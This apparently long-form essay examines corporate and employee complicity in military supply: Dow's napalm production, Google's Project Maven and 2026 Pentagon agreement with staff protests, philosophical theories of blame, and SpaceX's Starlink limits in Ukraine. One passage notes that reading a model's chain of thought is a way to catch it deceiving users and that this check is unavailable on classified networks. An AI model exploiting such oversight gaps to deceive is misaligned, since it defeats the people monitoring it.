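The campaign began in 1966, after residents of Redwood City, California, went to court to keep out a napalm bomb factory and lost. Activists then turned to Dow, which was much easier to reach than the Air Force because it sent recruiters to hundreds of colleges every year. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* dates the first campus demonstration to October 1966, at Berkeley. In January 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* printed colour photographs of Vietnamese whom napalm had mutilated, and the protests spread. In the oral history *E.N. (Ned) Brandt* (Brandt and Bohning, 1992), Ned Brandt, Dow's director of public relations during the protests, counted 226 major campus disturbances over three school years.

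The worst clash over Dow's recruiting took place at the University of Wisconsin in Madison on October 18, 1967. More than 200 students filled the corridors of the building where Dow was interviewing, according to the university's *Timeline*. Campus police tried to arrest a student who was blocking a door, but gave up when others held on to him. City police then arrived with helmets and riot sticks, and early in the afternoon they began hitting protesters and dragging them out. Witnesses disagree about whether the crowd had surged at the officers first. Outside, demonstrators threw rocks and bricks, and police used tear gas on the campus for the first time. Hospitals treated nearly 50 students and 19 officers, according to the university's *Protest Facts*. The next day, about 4,000 of the 17,000 students in the College of Letters and Science missed classes, four times the usual number.

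A week later, 250 students at Harvard barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. Dow's recruiters began signing in at motels as "Robert Miller" so nobody could find them.

The protests raised the share of the public that had heard of Dow from 38% to about 93% in three years, but they did little visible harm to its business. Time's *Employment How Dow Did* reported that the company interviewed 9,595 students between September 1967 and March 1968, 900 more than the year before. Some of them apparently came just to defy the demonstrators. Activists planning their own campaign against Dow admitted that a boycott of Saran Wrap had not worked so far. Dow reported record sales for 1969, and its earnings per share rose by 9%.

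Other effects on Dow are harder to measure. Its chairman, Carl Gerstacker, announced that the company had lost more than 5,000 stockholders in one year, its biggest drop ever. Brandt sometimes worked twenty hours a day on the protests and had time for nothing else. The chief recruiter worried about missing the "real bright, sensitive individual" who saw a mob and didn't want to push through it. Interview totals can't show whether he was right, because they don't count the people who stayed away.

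### How Dow defended the work

Doan insisted that Dow made napalm on principle rather than for profit. He thought a company should make what soldiers need in wartime if it can. He argued that American soldiers in Vietnam needed weapons to defend themselves, whatever people thought about how the United States had got into the war. He quoted letters from soldiers, including one from an infantry captain who wrote that napalm had saved countless American lives.

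Doan relied on the Pentagon in responding to the charge that napalm was burning civilians. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had written to Dow to deny that American forces used napalm indiscriminately. McNamara also cited the country's most senior general, Earle Wheeler, who maintained that the forces were as careful as they could be without severely hindering operations.

Critics compared Dow to the German industrialists who pleaded at Nuremberg that they had only followed orders. Doan replied that the American government, unlike Hitler's, still represented its people. He said Dow had also "made a moral judgment on the long-range goals of our government" and supported them, but would stop supporting the government if despots took over. Critics asked whether Dow would stand judgment if its choice proved wrong, and he said yes.

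This is a much better defence than obedience, because it accepts that a company has to judge its government for itself. But Doan's standard would justify refusal only in extreme cases. A democracy can do terrible things without becoming a despotism, and a company may support a government's long-range goals while objecting to one of its weapons. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, people also disagreed about how far an elected government's decision should settle such questions.

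The directors considered stopping. Doan later recalled a board meeting, in 1966 or 1967, at which they argued for a whole day without reaching a decision. Three or four of them looked ready to oppose napalm. The next morning each came to his office separately and told him that Dow should carry on. In May 1968 the board heard a lecture on the effects of napalm, organised by peace groups that hoped to change the directors' minds. The board then renewed the contract.

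The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a civil rights group of health workers, became a Dow shareholder when it received a gift of five shares. In March 1968 it proposed that Dow sell napalm only to buyers who gave "reasonable assurance" that they would not use it on human beings (Tamm, 1970, *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission*). This was an early attempt at a usage restriction. Dow refused to put the proposal to a vote, arguing that management should decide whom to sell to. The committee then proposed that Dow stop making napalm, and Dow again refused to hold a vote. After the committee won in an appeals court, Dow allowed a vote, and less than 3% of the voting stockholders supported the proposal.

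### How production ended

Dow's contract expired in May 1969, and the company quietly stopped making napalm. Time's *Corporations* reported that so few people noticed the change that Notre Dame students locked up a Dow recruiter months later to protest against napalm production.

Accounts differ on why Dow stopped making napalm. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Dow lost the bidding for the next contract in June 1969, and the protests may or may not have played a part. Propes writes that Dow gave up napalm because of the bad publicity. The legal scholar Haan (2019), in *Civil Rights and Shareholder Activism*, notes that production ended at about the time of the annual meeting that would have considered the committee's proposal. She thinks the public controversy and the shareholders almost certainly influenced Dow, although the company never conceded this. Both explanations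 could be true if Dow bid high and didn't mind losing, but this is a guess.

Propes identifies the new manufacturer as Diamond Plastics, a subsidiary of the American Electric Company in Long Beach, not far from Dow's plant in Torrance. Diamond Plastics also attracted some protests. One activist lit napalm in a roasting pan at the lectern of Long Beach City Hall and had great trouble putting it out.

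The campaign may have led Dow to stop making napalm, but it probably did not prevent napalm's use in the war. Napalm continued to reach Vietnam. In November 1971 a lorry full of it ran off a suburban road in California on its way to a naval weapons station, and in June 1972 a television crew filmed the napalm attack that burned a girl named Kim Phúc. The yearly totals in Neer's notes stop at 1968, so they can't rule out a brief shortage while production moved, but nothing suggests there was one.

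In October 1967, fourteen staff members of the *Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper, predicted that dozens of companies would compete for the napalm contract if Dow refused it. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that refusing changes nothing because another supplier will do the work. The prediction was roughly right, though one firm taking over in 1969 doesn't show how quickly the Air Force could have replaced its only supplier in 1967.

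The protests may also have affected the war by changing what Americans thought of it. Jean Ponder Allen, whose husband was an officer in Vietnam, remembered that television pictures of the fighting and the protests made her ask what she was doing to keep the war going. But Americans had many reasons to turn against the war, and it is hard to say how much the Dow protests contributed. After the clash at Wisconsin, much of the students' anger was at the police and the university.

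### How much blame Dow bears

To assign blame with Lepora and Goodin's formula, we first have to specify the wrong. People who thought the whole war unjust considered every napalm attack wrong. The narrower charge that American forces burned villagers is a better test because it doesn't depend on whether the war was just.

A United Nations expert group reported in 1972 that, by one field observation, about a third of napalm casualties were likely to die within half an hour. Nobody knows how many of napalm's victims were civilians. American investigators estimated in 1971 that American forces and American-supplied weapons had killed 150,000 Vietnamese civilians since 1965, but this figure covers every kind of weapon. Killing even a small fraction of that number with napalm would be a grave wrong.

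Dow also acted freely. It bid for the contract and renewed it, while other manufacturers left the business. It knew that it was contributing to napalm attacks, but it could dispute whether the attacks were burning civilians, and in 1965 its ignorance may have been a fair excuse. After the *Ramparts* photographs it had every reason to find out, and to its credit it sent H. Charles Scharnweber of its medical division to Vietnam to investigate. He reported that he could find no women or children whom napalm had killed, and he attributed the burns he saw to careless use of gasoline.

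But this was weak evidence. Surgeons at a civilian hospital in South Vietnam rarely saw napalm burns either, and they concluded that napalm was more likely to kill its victims than to leave them needing treatment. If they were right, a visitor would have found few burned survivors however many villagers the bombs had hit. McNamara's assurances were only slightly better evidence, since he ran the organisation being accused. Dow could also have foreseen some of the danger itself. Susan O'Neill, an army nurse in Vietnam, described treating American soldiers who were burned when the wind shifted. If napalm could burn the troops it was supposed to protect, it could also burn a village near its target.

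Dow's contribution was large. As the only producer, it had a centrality close to 1 for napalm attacks in the last years of its contract. Its centrality to the bombing as a whole was much lower, since napalm made up about 10% of the munitions that fighter-bombers used. Dow was a plan-taker, because the Air Force chose the recipe, and commanders and pilots chose the targets. But Dow had made the napalm to be used as an incendiary weapon, and the commanders and pilots were choosing where to use it. The military used up its napalm and needed more, so each time Dow renewed its contract it made a new contribution, knowing more than it had before.

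Shared purpose is difficult to assess in Dow's case. There is no sign that anyone at Dow wanted to burn villagers, but Doan wrote that the company supported the government's long-range goals. A firm that only wanted the $5 million would not have needed to support them. His claim therefore clears Dow of greed, but it also means Dow shared more of the military's purpose. Whether that should count against Dow depends on whether those goals were bad, which the formula doesn't take into account.

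Suppose Dow's responsibility is scored at 0.9, the badness of the wrong at 0.8, Dow's contribution at 0.6 and its shared purpose at 0.2. Its blame would then be about 0.61, or 0.43 with no shared purpose. With equally rough numbers, the blame score was 0.78 for the imaginary provider that tuned a model for a militia's unlawful targeting, and 0.04 for the one that sold the militia an ordinary subscription.

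This blame is only pro tanto, so Dow might still have been right to make napalm. The strongest case for making it begins with the soldiers, many of whom were conscripts with no say in the war. Some of them would have died without napalm. For example, troops buried barrels of it around their camps to stop attackers at the last line of defence, where few civilians were likely to be. If Dow had refused, it would have risked these men's lives on its own opinion of the war. It would also have overruled an elected government about what its army needed, on which a chemical company has no special expertise.

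The need to protect soldiers justifies some uses of napalm, but Dow supplied it for all of them. As the sole supplier, Dow had unusual bargaining power and could have asked for limits on dropping napalm near villages. Doan mentions no such request in his statement. The Pentagon might have refused and found another supplier, but then Dow would have lost a contract that, by its own account, hardly mattered to it. I think the case against Dow is stronger for the years after 1966, because protecting soldiers was a reason to supply napalm with conditions, and Dow supplied it without any.

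### Napalm and general-purpose products

Dow made more than 800 other products, and many of them went to Vietnam too. Time's *Students Ire Against Fire* (1967) mentioned water-purifying chemicals, cold medicines and insecticides. Students were protesting against the napalm, not the cold medicine. An ordinary subscription to an AI model is more like the medicine than the napalm, because most of its uses are harmless.

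Selling a general-purpose product isn't always innocent. Polystyrene is used in packaging and toys as well as napalm. A company that sells it on the open market knows almost nothing about where it will end up, but a company that delivers it to a napalm factory knows as much about its use as the factory does. Similarly, a provider that sells a model to a military headquarters knows more about its use than one that sells the same model to the public, and a provider that fine-tunes the model to pick bombing targets is about as close to the use as Dow was. That provider may not know whether the targets will be lawful, but Dow also didn't know where each bomb would fall.

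An AI provider also has choices that Dow lacked. If Dow had accepted the Medical Committee's condition, it could have sold almost no napalm, because the military wanted napalm mainly for attacking people and the places where they sheltered, and had failed in its attempts to burn down the jungle with it. A provider can forbid the use of its model for targeting and still sell it for translation or logistics. It can also try to make the model better at telling civilians from soldiers, whereas no improvement in Dow's manufacturing would have made napalm less likely to burn civilians.

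Dow had one advantage over some AI providers. Napalm runs out, so a supplier that changed its mind could prevent the harm further deliveries would cause, whereas a customer with its own copy of a model can keep using it.

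## Google's Pentagon work and its employees' protests, 2018 to 2026

Google's most persistent critics on military work have been the people who build its products. Dow's critics were mostly students, who could block its recruiters but had no part in making napalm. In 2018 Google's employees got the company to give up a Pentagon contract, but in 2026 they failed to stop it from signing a much broader agreement. Their protests also raise the question of what it means to blame a company for an agreement when most of the people who work there had no say in it and some of them fought it.

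### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. The military used the results to choose targets, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google supplied software that picked out objects in the footage. It defended the work by saying that people would review whatever the software flagged.

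The contract was small for Google. Managers told staff it was worth about $9 million. According to internal emails that the technology site Gizmodo obtained in 2018, it was worth at least $15 million, and the budget might grow to $250 million.

About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned. The petition asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. Google's leaders first defended the contract, but in June 2018 they announced that they would not renew it when it expired the following year.

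Days later Google published a set of AI principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the fullest account of what became of these promises. Its author, Alex Turner, is a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. He recalls that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018. DeepMind and several of its leaders also signed a public pledge that year never to support lethal autonomous weapons. But Google said it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

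As with napalm, the supplier's withdrawal did not end the Maven programme. Business Insider reported in 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's work.

### The return to military work

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing the change. The post cited worldwide competition in AI and called on companies and governments to work together on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In May 2025, Google announced that customers could run Gemini, its family of AI models, on secret and top secret systems.

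The new protests began in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In January, after federal agents shot two people dead in Minneapolis, Turner began trying to stop Google selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He soon turned to the Pentagon negotiations, and he and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In March, Dean and other staff signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

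Turner also drafted a 25-page set of contract terms and oversight rules, partly on his holiday time. It would have banned autonomous targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, including two people from Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. If managers overruled the body, the AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report. Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict. Junior colleagues told him one would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

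On April 27, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that more than 600 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They included about 20 directors and vice presidents who gave their names. The employees asked Google to "reject any classified workloads". Rejecting all classified work would have ruled out harmless uses too, but Google can't refuse only the harmful uses if it can't see what the military does with a model. Turner doubted that this was the right limit, but he signed because he thought it was better than none.

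News that Google had signed came out the same day. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks. About a thousand people eventually signed the letter.

Google's agreement permits use for any lawful government purpose. It states that the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight or domestic mass surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's agreement was stricter on both points, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

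A week after the deal, DeepMind staff in Britain tried to form a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of those who voted backed the bid, but only members of the Communication Workers Union could vote. Recognition would have covered about 1,000 people tied to the London office. The organisers wanted Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its old promise on weapons. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right for every employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google replied that the request was at a very early stage and that there had been no vote to unionise.

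A few people left. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, resigned in June and said that management had "lost its moral compass". When Turner published his account in July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew had left over the deal. Dean left by early August, without saying publicly that the Pentagon was the reason. In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, says Kirsch thought that Google's oversight of military uses was inadequate, and that the company seemed to know little about them and have no power to veto them. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its own policies and principles. More employees were leaving or preparing to leave, but the BBC gave no total.

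### Why the first protest moved Google and the second did not

So much changed between 2018 and 2026 that nobody outside Google's leadership can say with confidence which difference mattered. Four times as many people signed in 2018 as in 2026, and Google could meet their most immediate demand by giving up one small contract. In 2026 the protesters asked it to abandon a line of business it had spent a year preparing for. Google also had more rivals by then, and could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering military contractors to stop using its products.

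We can only guess how far any of this swayed Google's leaders. Many current and former employees think staff have lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven (and is not the Fortune reporter of the same surname), blames layoffs and the hope that AI will replace engineers. She also says Google learned from Maven to make organising harder, and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This fits a DeepMind researcher's remark to Fortune that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. But the difficulty of organising better explains why fewer people signed than why Google ignored those who did.

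Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. Google sells a great deal to the government, faces antitrust cases, and had just seen what happened to Anthropic. But fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Google withdrew its pledge on weapons a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Google did so two weeks after President Trump took office, however, so fear may already have played some part. After the deal, managers told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military. Fear could also explain the memo, but the simplest reading is that Google's leaders had changed their minds about military work and wanted the business.

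If so, Google was moving towards an attitude already common in the industry. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. He argues that the Pentagon's contracting rules were among the biggest things putting them off.

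The public also paid less attention to Google's agreement than to OpenAI's. After staff objected and customers boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI said it would renegotiate part of its agreement. So a provider could still make concessions to its critics in 2026, under the same government and with the same rivals. This makes customer pressure a promising explanation, but one comparison can't prove it.

The second protest may also have had some effect, although it did not get any binding restrictions into the contract. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had pulled out of Maven, and that the signatures on the court brief had added to their doubts. If that is right, the protesters made Google a less attractive supplier for a while.

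### Whether a company can be to blame

People who blame Google for the agreement might mean only certain executives, but the American philosopher Peter French thought they could mean the company itself. In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), he argued that a company is a moral agent in its own right because it has a procedure for making decisions. The procedure consists of a chart of who reports to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules and policies for telling when a decision counts as the company's own. When people decide something through this procedure, their separate acts become an act of the company, done for the company's own reasons.

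Those reasons need not be anyone's personal motives. Suppose one manager supports a military contract because he wants a bonus, and another because her brother is a soldier. Google's reason for signing is still the one found in its policies and the papers considered at the meeting, such as the aim of working with governments on national security.

French's argument makes it plausible that companies act on purpose, but that isn't enough for blame, since a cat also acts on purpose when it kills a robin. Philip Pettit, in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), set out three conditions for holding any agent responsible, whether a person or an organisation:

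1. The agent faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It can judge the options, because it understands what is at stake and has access to the relevant evidence.
3. It has enough control to choose between the options on the basis of that judgment.

Pettit thinks companies can meet all three. A company can certainly face a morally significant choice. It is less obvious that it can judge anything, as opposed to containing people who judge. Pettit's reply relies on the fact that a group's judgment can differ from the judgment of every member. Suppose three executives agree that Google should sign a contract only if the military will obey the law, soldiers will check the model's output, and any abuses will come to light. They disagree about which of these is true:

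| | Military will obey the law | Soldiers will check the output | Abuses will come to light | So Google should sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second executive | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the executives vote only on whether to sign, they reject the contract unanimously. But if Google's procedure is to vote on each condition and follow the result, Google signs, and every executive can truthfully say they were against it. If only individuals can be at fault, it may then be hard to find anyone to blame for a bad contract.

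Real executives would probably notice that they were about to do something none of them wanted, and would be at fault if they let it happen, so the example does not show that blame often falls on a company alone. But it does show that a company's view is not just the sum of its members' views. Large organisations, where no one person sees all the reasons for a decision, have milder versions of the same problem.

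A company can know and want things in a similar sense. *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan, 2021) adopts an account that Pettit developed with Christian List, on which a *group agent* is an organisation whose procedures let it form judgments and act on them. For example, if the oil company BP acts as though lower safety standards will raise its profits, and tends to accept what follows from that, then it believes they will. If it acts in ways likely to bring about high profits, then it wants them. This doesn't require BP to have feelings, and it is enough for Lepora and Goodin's formula to apply to companies.

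By these standards, Google was responsible for signing the agreement. The choice was morally significant, and Google was free to refuse, although refusing might have been expensive. Google was also able to judge the terms, because it had lawyers, a review process and a long critique by one of its own scientists, which had reached the head of DeepMind. Google can't plead ignorance of what the critique said, even if it was left unread.

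Google's responsibility for a particular use of Gemini is harder to establish. If an officer uses the model to plan an unlawful raid, Google will probably not know about it and could not veto it, so at that moment it fails Pettit's second and third conditions. But it fails them because of terms it accepted. Similarly, a driver who takes off his glasses is still to blame for hitting a cyclist he couldn't see. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, since the military has good reasons to keep its operations secret. Still, Google could have asked for binding limits, or for independent checks by people with security clearance, without reading any secret prompts itself.

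Some philosophers hold that only individuals can be to blame. Manuel Velasquez gave a well-known version of this argument in 1983. He argued that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with their own body. A company has no body, so everything it "does" is done by a person, and that person is to blame. Critics of blaming companies also worry that it lets guilty managers escape blame while shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong bear the punishment.

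Velasquez is right that a company can't act unless people do, but that doesn't mean each thing it does is the act of some individual. No one person at Google negotiated the agreement, removed the pledge, built the classified service and left Turner's proposal unanswered. Many critics object to these things taken together, and Google, which did them all, is the only organisation that can put most of them right. On the concern that managers could hide behind the company, Collins and de Haan treat blame for a group and blame for its members as separate levels, neither of which entails or rules out the other. An executive can therefore be to blame even when the company is fully to blame. The worry about innocent shareholders is a good reason to be careful with fines, but one can blame a company without fining it.

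### What the staff answer for

Suppose that a military intelligence unit uses Gemini to draw up lists of peaceful protesters, and that the government then jails them. If Google is complicit, there is still the question of what its employees are to blame for. Collins and de Haan distinguish the *scope* of someone's blame, which is what they are to blame for, from its *degree*, which is how much they are to blame for it. People tend to confuse the two. If two drunk drivers are equally reckless but only one kills a pedestrian, only that driver is to blame for a death, so their blame differs in scope but not in degree.

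Each member of a group might be responsible for only their own contribution, for that and part of what others did, or for everything the group did. Kutz, who bases complicity on the intention to take part, chooses the last. Collins and de Haan think this is often too harsh. In one of their examples, three siblings want to protect the youngest in the family from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off. The eldest beats him up, which the other two neither knew about nor expected. All three intended to protect the child, but it seems wrong to hold the two who only talked responsible for the beating.

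In their own account, the more the members of a group share intentions, influence each other, and know about each other's intentions and influence, the more each member is responsible for what the others do. Each is responsible for everything the others do only when all three ties are as strong as possible. Influence includes influence that someone could reasonably have used but didn't.

An executive who signs the agreement has strong ties of all these kinds. He knows the terms, he intends the company and the Pentagon to carry them out together, and his decision changes the work of thousands of people. He is responsible for the agreement and for much of what his staff do under it. He may also be responsible for part of what the intelligence unit does, if he gave up the means of stopping it. He can't claim that he intended only to sell software, because he chose to sell it on those terms.

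An engineer assigned to the contract has less influence over whether the contract exists, but may know more about how the customer uses the model. If she removes a safeguard at the unit's request, knowing that it was blocking searches for protesters, her plans fit closely with the unit's, and she is responsible for those searches as well as for her own code. If she only keeps the servers running, and nobody tells her what they are for, she is responsible for little beyond her own work.

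The hardest case is the researcher who made Gemini better at reasoning, or at reading long documents, and never dealt with the Pentagon. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". Such a researcher shares no plan with the intelligence unit and has no influence over the unit. Collins and de Haan note that most employees of large companies don't intend the company's ends and mostly just want to earn a living. So the researcher is probably responsible only for a small improvement to a model with many uses, most of them harmless.

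According to Turner, Google never announced the agreement to its staff. Collins and de Haan observe that many large companies keep junior employees ignorant of the harm they do, which limits what those employees are responsible for. By the same reasoning, keeping quiet about the deal protected Google's staff from blame and left more of the blame with the people who kept quiet.

Their treatment of unused influence has awkward results for prominent people. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and he infers from its weak terms that Dean made no such threat. The inference is shaky, because Google might have let Dean go and signed anyway. Pichai did try to keep Dean when he left that summer, which suggests that he had some leverage but doesn't show how much. By their account, then, whether Dean shares blame for the deal depends on whether a threat would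 have worked, and he may never have made one. The question doesn't arise for a junior engineer with no leverage, but it does for Dean, who did more in public than any other Google executive.

Collins and de Haan's account of degree is less convincing. They suggest that the harm a group does sets upper and lower limits on each member's blame, and that the member's own conduct determines where their blame falls within those limits. In their made-up numbers, someone who helps steal a wallet might score between 1 and 20, and someone who contributes to genocide between 2,000 and 3,000. The limits rightly make even the most eager pickpocket less blameworthy than someone who took part in genocide. But the lower limit assigns too much blame to distant contributors. Suppose a researcher was slightly careless about where her work might go, and an army used it in a massacre. If she bears any blame at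 all, she scores at least 2,000, a hundred times the score of the worst wallet thief. It would be better to keep the upper limit and drop the lower one.

### Complicity and the job itself

The protesters were also troubled by the kind of work they were now doing, which counting contributions leaves out. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) bases complicity on people's professional roles. She starts from Kutz's example of Miriam, who leans towards pacifism but does research in a university laboratory on technology that will probably end up in weapons. The Defense Department pays for the research. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks she can't sincerely believe this, given what she does all day. Pauer-Studer replies that people are very good at deceiving themselves, so Miriam may well believe it, and that what matters is whether the belief makes sense.

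Every profession has a standard that defines success in it. A judge, for example, has to aim at justice, and someone who stops caring about justice altogether is a judge in name only. Pauer-Studer argues that people can't clear themselves by appealing to a professional standard if their institution makes that standard impossible to meet.

Pauer-Studer's main case is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Morgen took risks to prosecute SS men for corruption and for killings that their superiors had not ordered. He had the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz arrested for 2,000 murders, and obtained an arrest warrant for Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, on a charge of misappropriating diamonds. After the war he described himself as a judge who had fought for justice. But the highest authority in his court system was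 Heinrich Himmler, who had ordered the worst of the crimes. Such a court could not aim at justice, so the role Morgen claimed did not exist there. She concludes that he was complicit, although he wanted no part in the extermination of the Jews and was shocked to discover it.

Google is nothing like the SS, which limits what the argument can establish about Google's staff. The SS corrupted everything its judges did, but one military contract doesn't make honest research impossible at a company that also runs a search engine. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. An engineer on such a project can coherently say that she is helping to run the power grid.

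The argument is stronger against people whose job is to make sure Google's models are safe. One of the main ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. Turner points out that Google's staff can't do this on a classified network, and that the military may have nobody trained to do it. A safety researcher can still say that she protects ordinary users of Gemini, but not that she makes sure it is safe wherever Google deploys it, because the agreement prevents anyone at Google from doing that.

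An employee who readily admits to building whatever sells has no such problem with coherence. On Pauer-Studer's view, his description of his work is coherent but doesn't excuse him. A more serious weakness of her account is that it gives no measure of how complicit someone is. A safety researcher could use it to see that one of her excuses fails, but not to judge how much she is to blame.

### Protesting, staying and leaving

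Google kept Turner's contributions to its models when he resigned. Whether they count against him depends mainly on what he could have known when he made them. Until February 2025, Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. Its researchers had good reason to rely on that promise, especially since Google had shown with Maven that it would give up military work. When Google withdrew the promise, they had some warning that the military might use their work, and once they learned of the agreement, they knew it might. So a researcher who improved Gemini in 2023 has a much better excuse than one who made the same improvement in late 2026.

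Resigning stops new contributions, but people can also stop contributing without resigning. Biddle reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She did not leave the company until October 20. If her share stopped growing, it did so in April, when she stopped working.

By contrast, someone who signs a letter and then goes back to improving Gemini helps the Pentagon as much as if she hadn't signed. But the letter is evidence that she doesn't share the Pentagon's purposes, which lowers her blame in Lepora and Goodin's formula, and signing it uses whatever influence she has. In Collins and de Haan's view, people are responsible for what they could reasonably have prevented but didn't try to, so someone who tried hard and failed is much less responsible for failing to prevent the harm.

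The usual argument for staying is that good people can then influence decisions. Hassabis has defended his own position this way, as a seat at the table. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat for this agreement and that it contains no binding limits. This challenge is fair but not decisive, because outsiders can't see what a senior person prevented. Turner himself mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. The argument would be more persuasive if its proponents said in advance what would make them leave, since otherwise it can justify staying whatever the company does.

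Staying is also harder to defend for those who signed the 2018 pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that they should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or quit. Breaking a promise is a separate wrong from complicity, and it doesn't depend on what the Pentagon does with Gemini. But it isn't clear that they have broken the pledge. The agreement doesn't commit Google to building autonomous weapons, and a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on a drone. If that changes, the pledge will be much harder to reconcile with the agreement.

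Fear of retaliation can excuse an employee's silence, though an engineer on a work visa has a better excuse than an executive who could easily retire. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of retaliation, and that in principle her contract forbids her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

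The right to refuse work that the union demands would let some employees keep their jobs without contributing to what they think is wrong. An engineer could decline to work on the Pentagon contract and work on maps instead. It would help a researcher who improves Gemini itself much less, because the Pentagon gets the same improvements as everyone else. She could avoid contributing only by refusing to work on Google's main AI product, which would probably mean finding another job.

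## SpaceX's limits on Starlink in Ukraine, from 2022

Critics of Dow and Google wanted those companies to stop supplying a military, but in Ukraine people blame SpaceX for refusing. SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite network that provides internet access through terminals the size of a pizza box. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for terminals. Ten hours later Musk announced that the service was on. Ukrainian soldiers came to use it to talk to their commanders, watch Russian positions from drones and aim artillery. Fedorov said doctors also relied on it during complex surgery.

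### What happened near Crimea

In September 2022, Ukraine tried to use sea drones to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. The drones needed a Starlink connection but had none near Crimea.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gave a detailed account a year later. In the passage that Snopes (2023) quotes, Musk decides that the attack could be "a disaster for the world" and secretly tells his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk objected at once, saying that SpaceX had deactivated nothing because the regions in question "were not activated" (Fortune, 2023). He said he had received an emergency request to extend the service to Sevastopol and had turned it down.

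Isaacson then corrected his account. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes his new version, in which the Ukrainians wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea and asked Musk to enable it, but he did not. CNN and The Washington Post also corrected their reports.

The corrections differ slightly from Musk's account. The Washington Post's notice, which Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* reproduces, stated that he "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack, which implies it had once been on. According to MEAWW's *Elon Musk biographer now claims SpaceX boss did not turn off Starlink*, Isaacson also presented the earlier date of the policy as something Musk "now says", so the corrected story depends heavily on Musk's word. It is fairly safe to say that there was no coverage near Crimea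 that night and that Musk refused to provide it, but whether there had ever been any is still in dispute.

### The reported shutdown around Kherson

Reuters (2025) described a different and more serious incident from the same month. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake, including Kherson in the south. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for the failure to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine later took the town.

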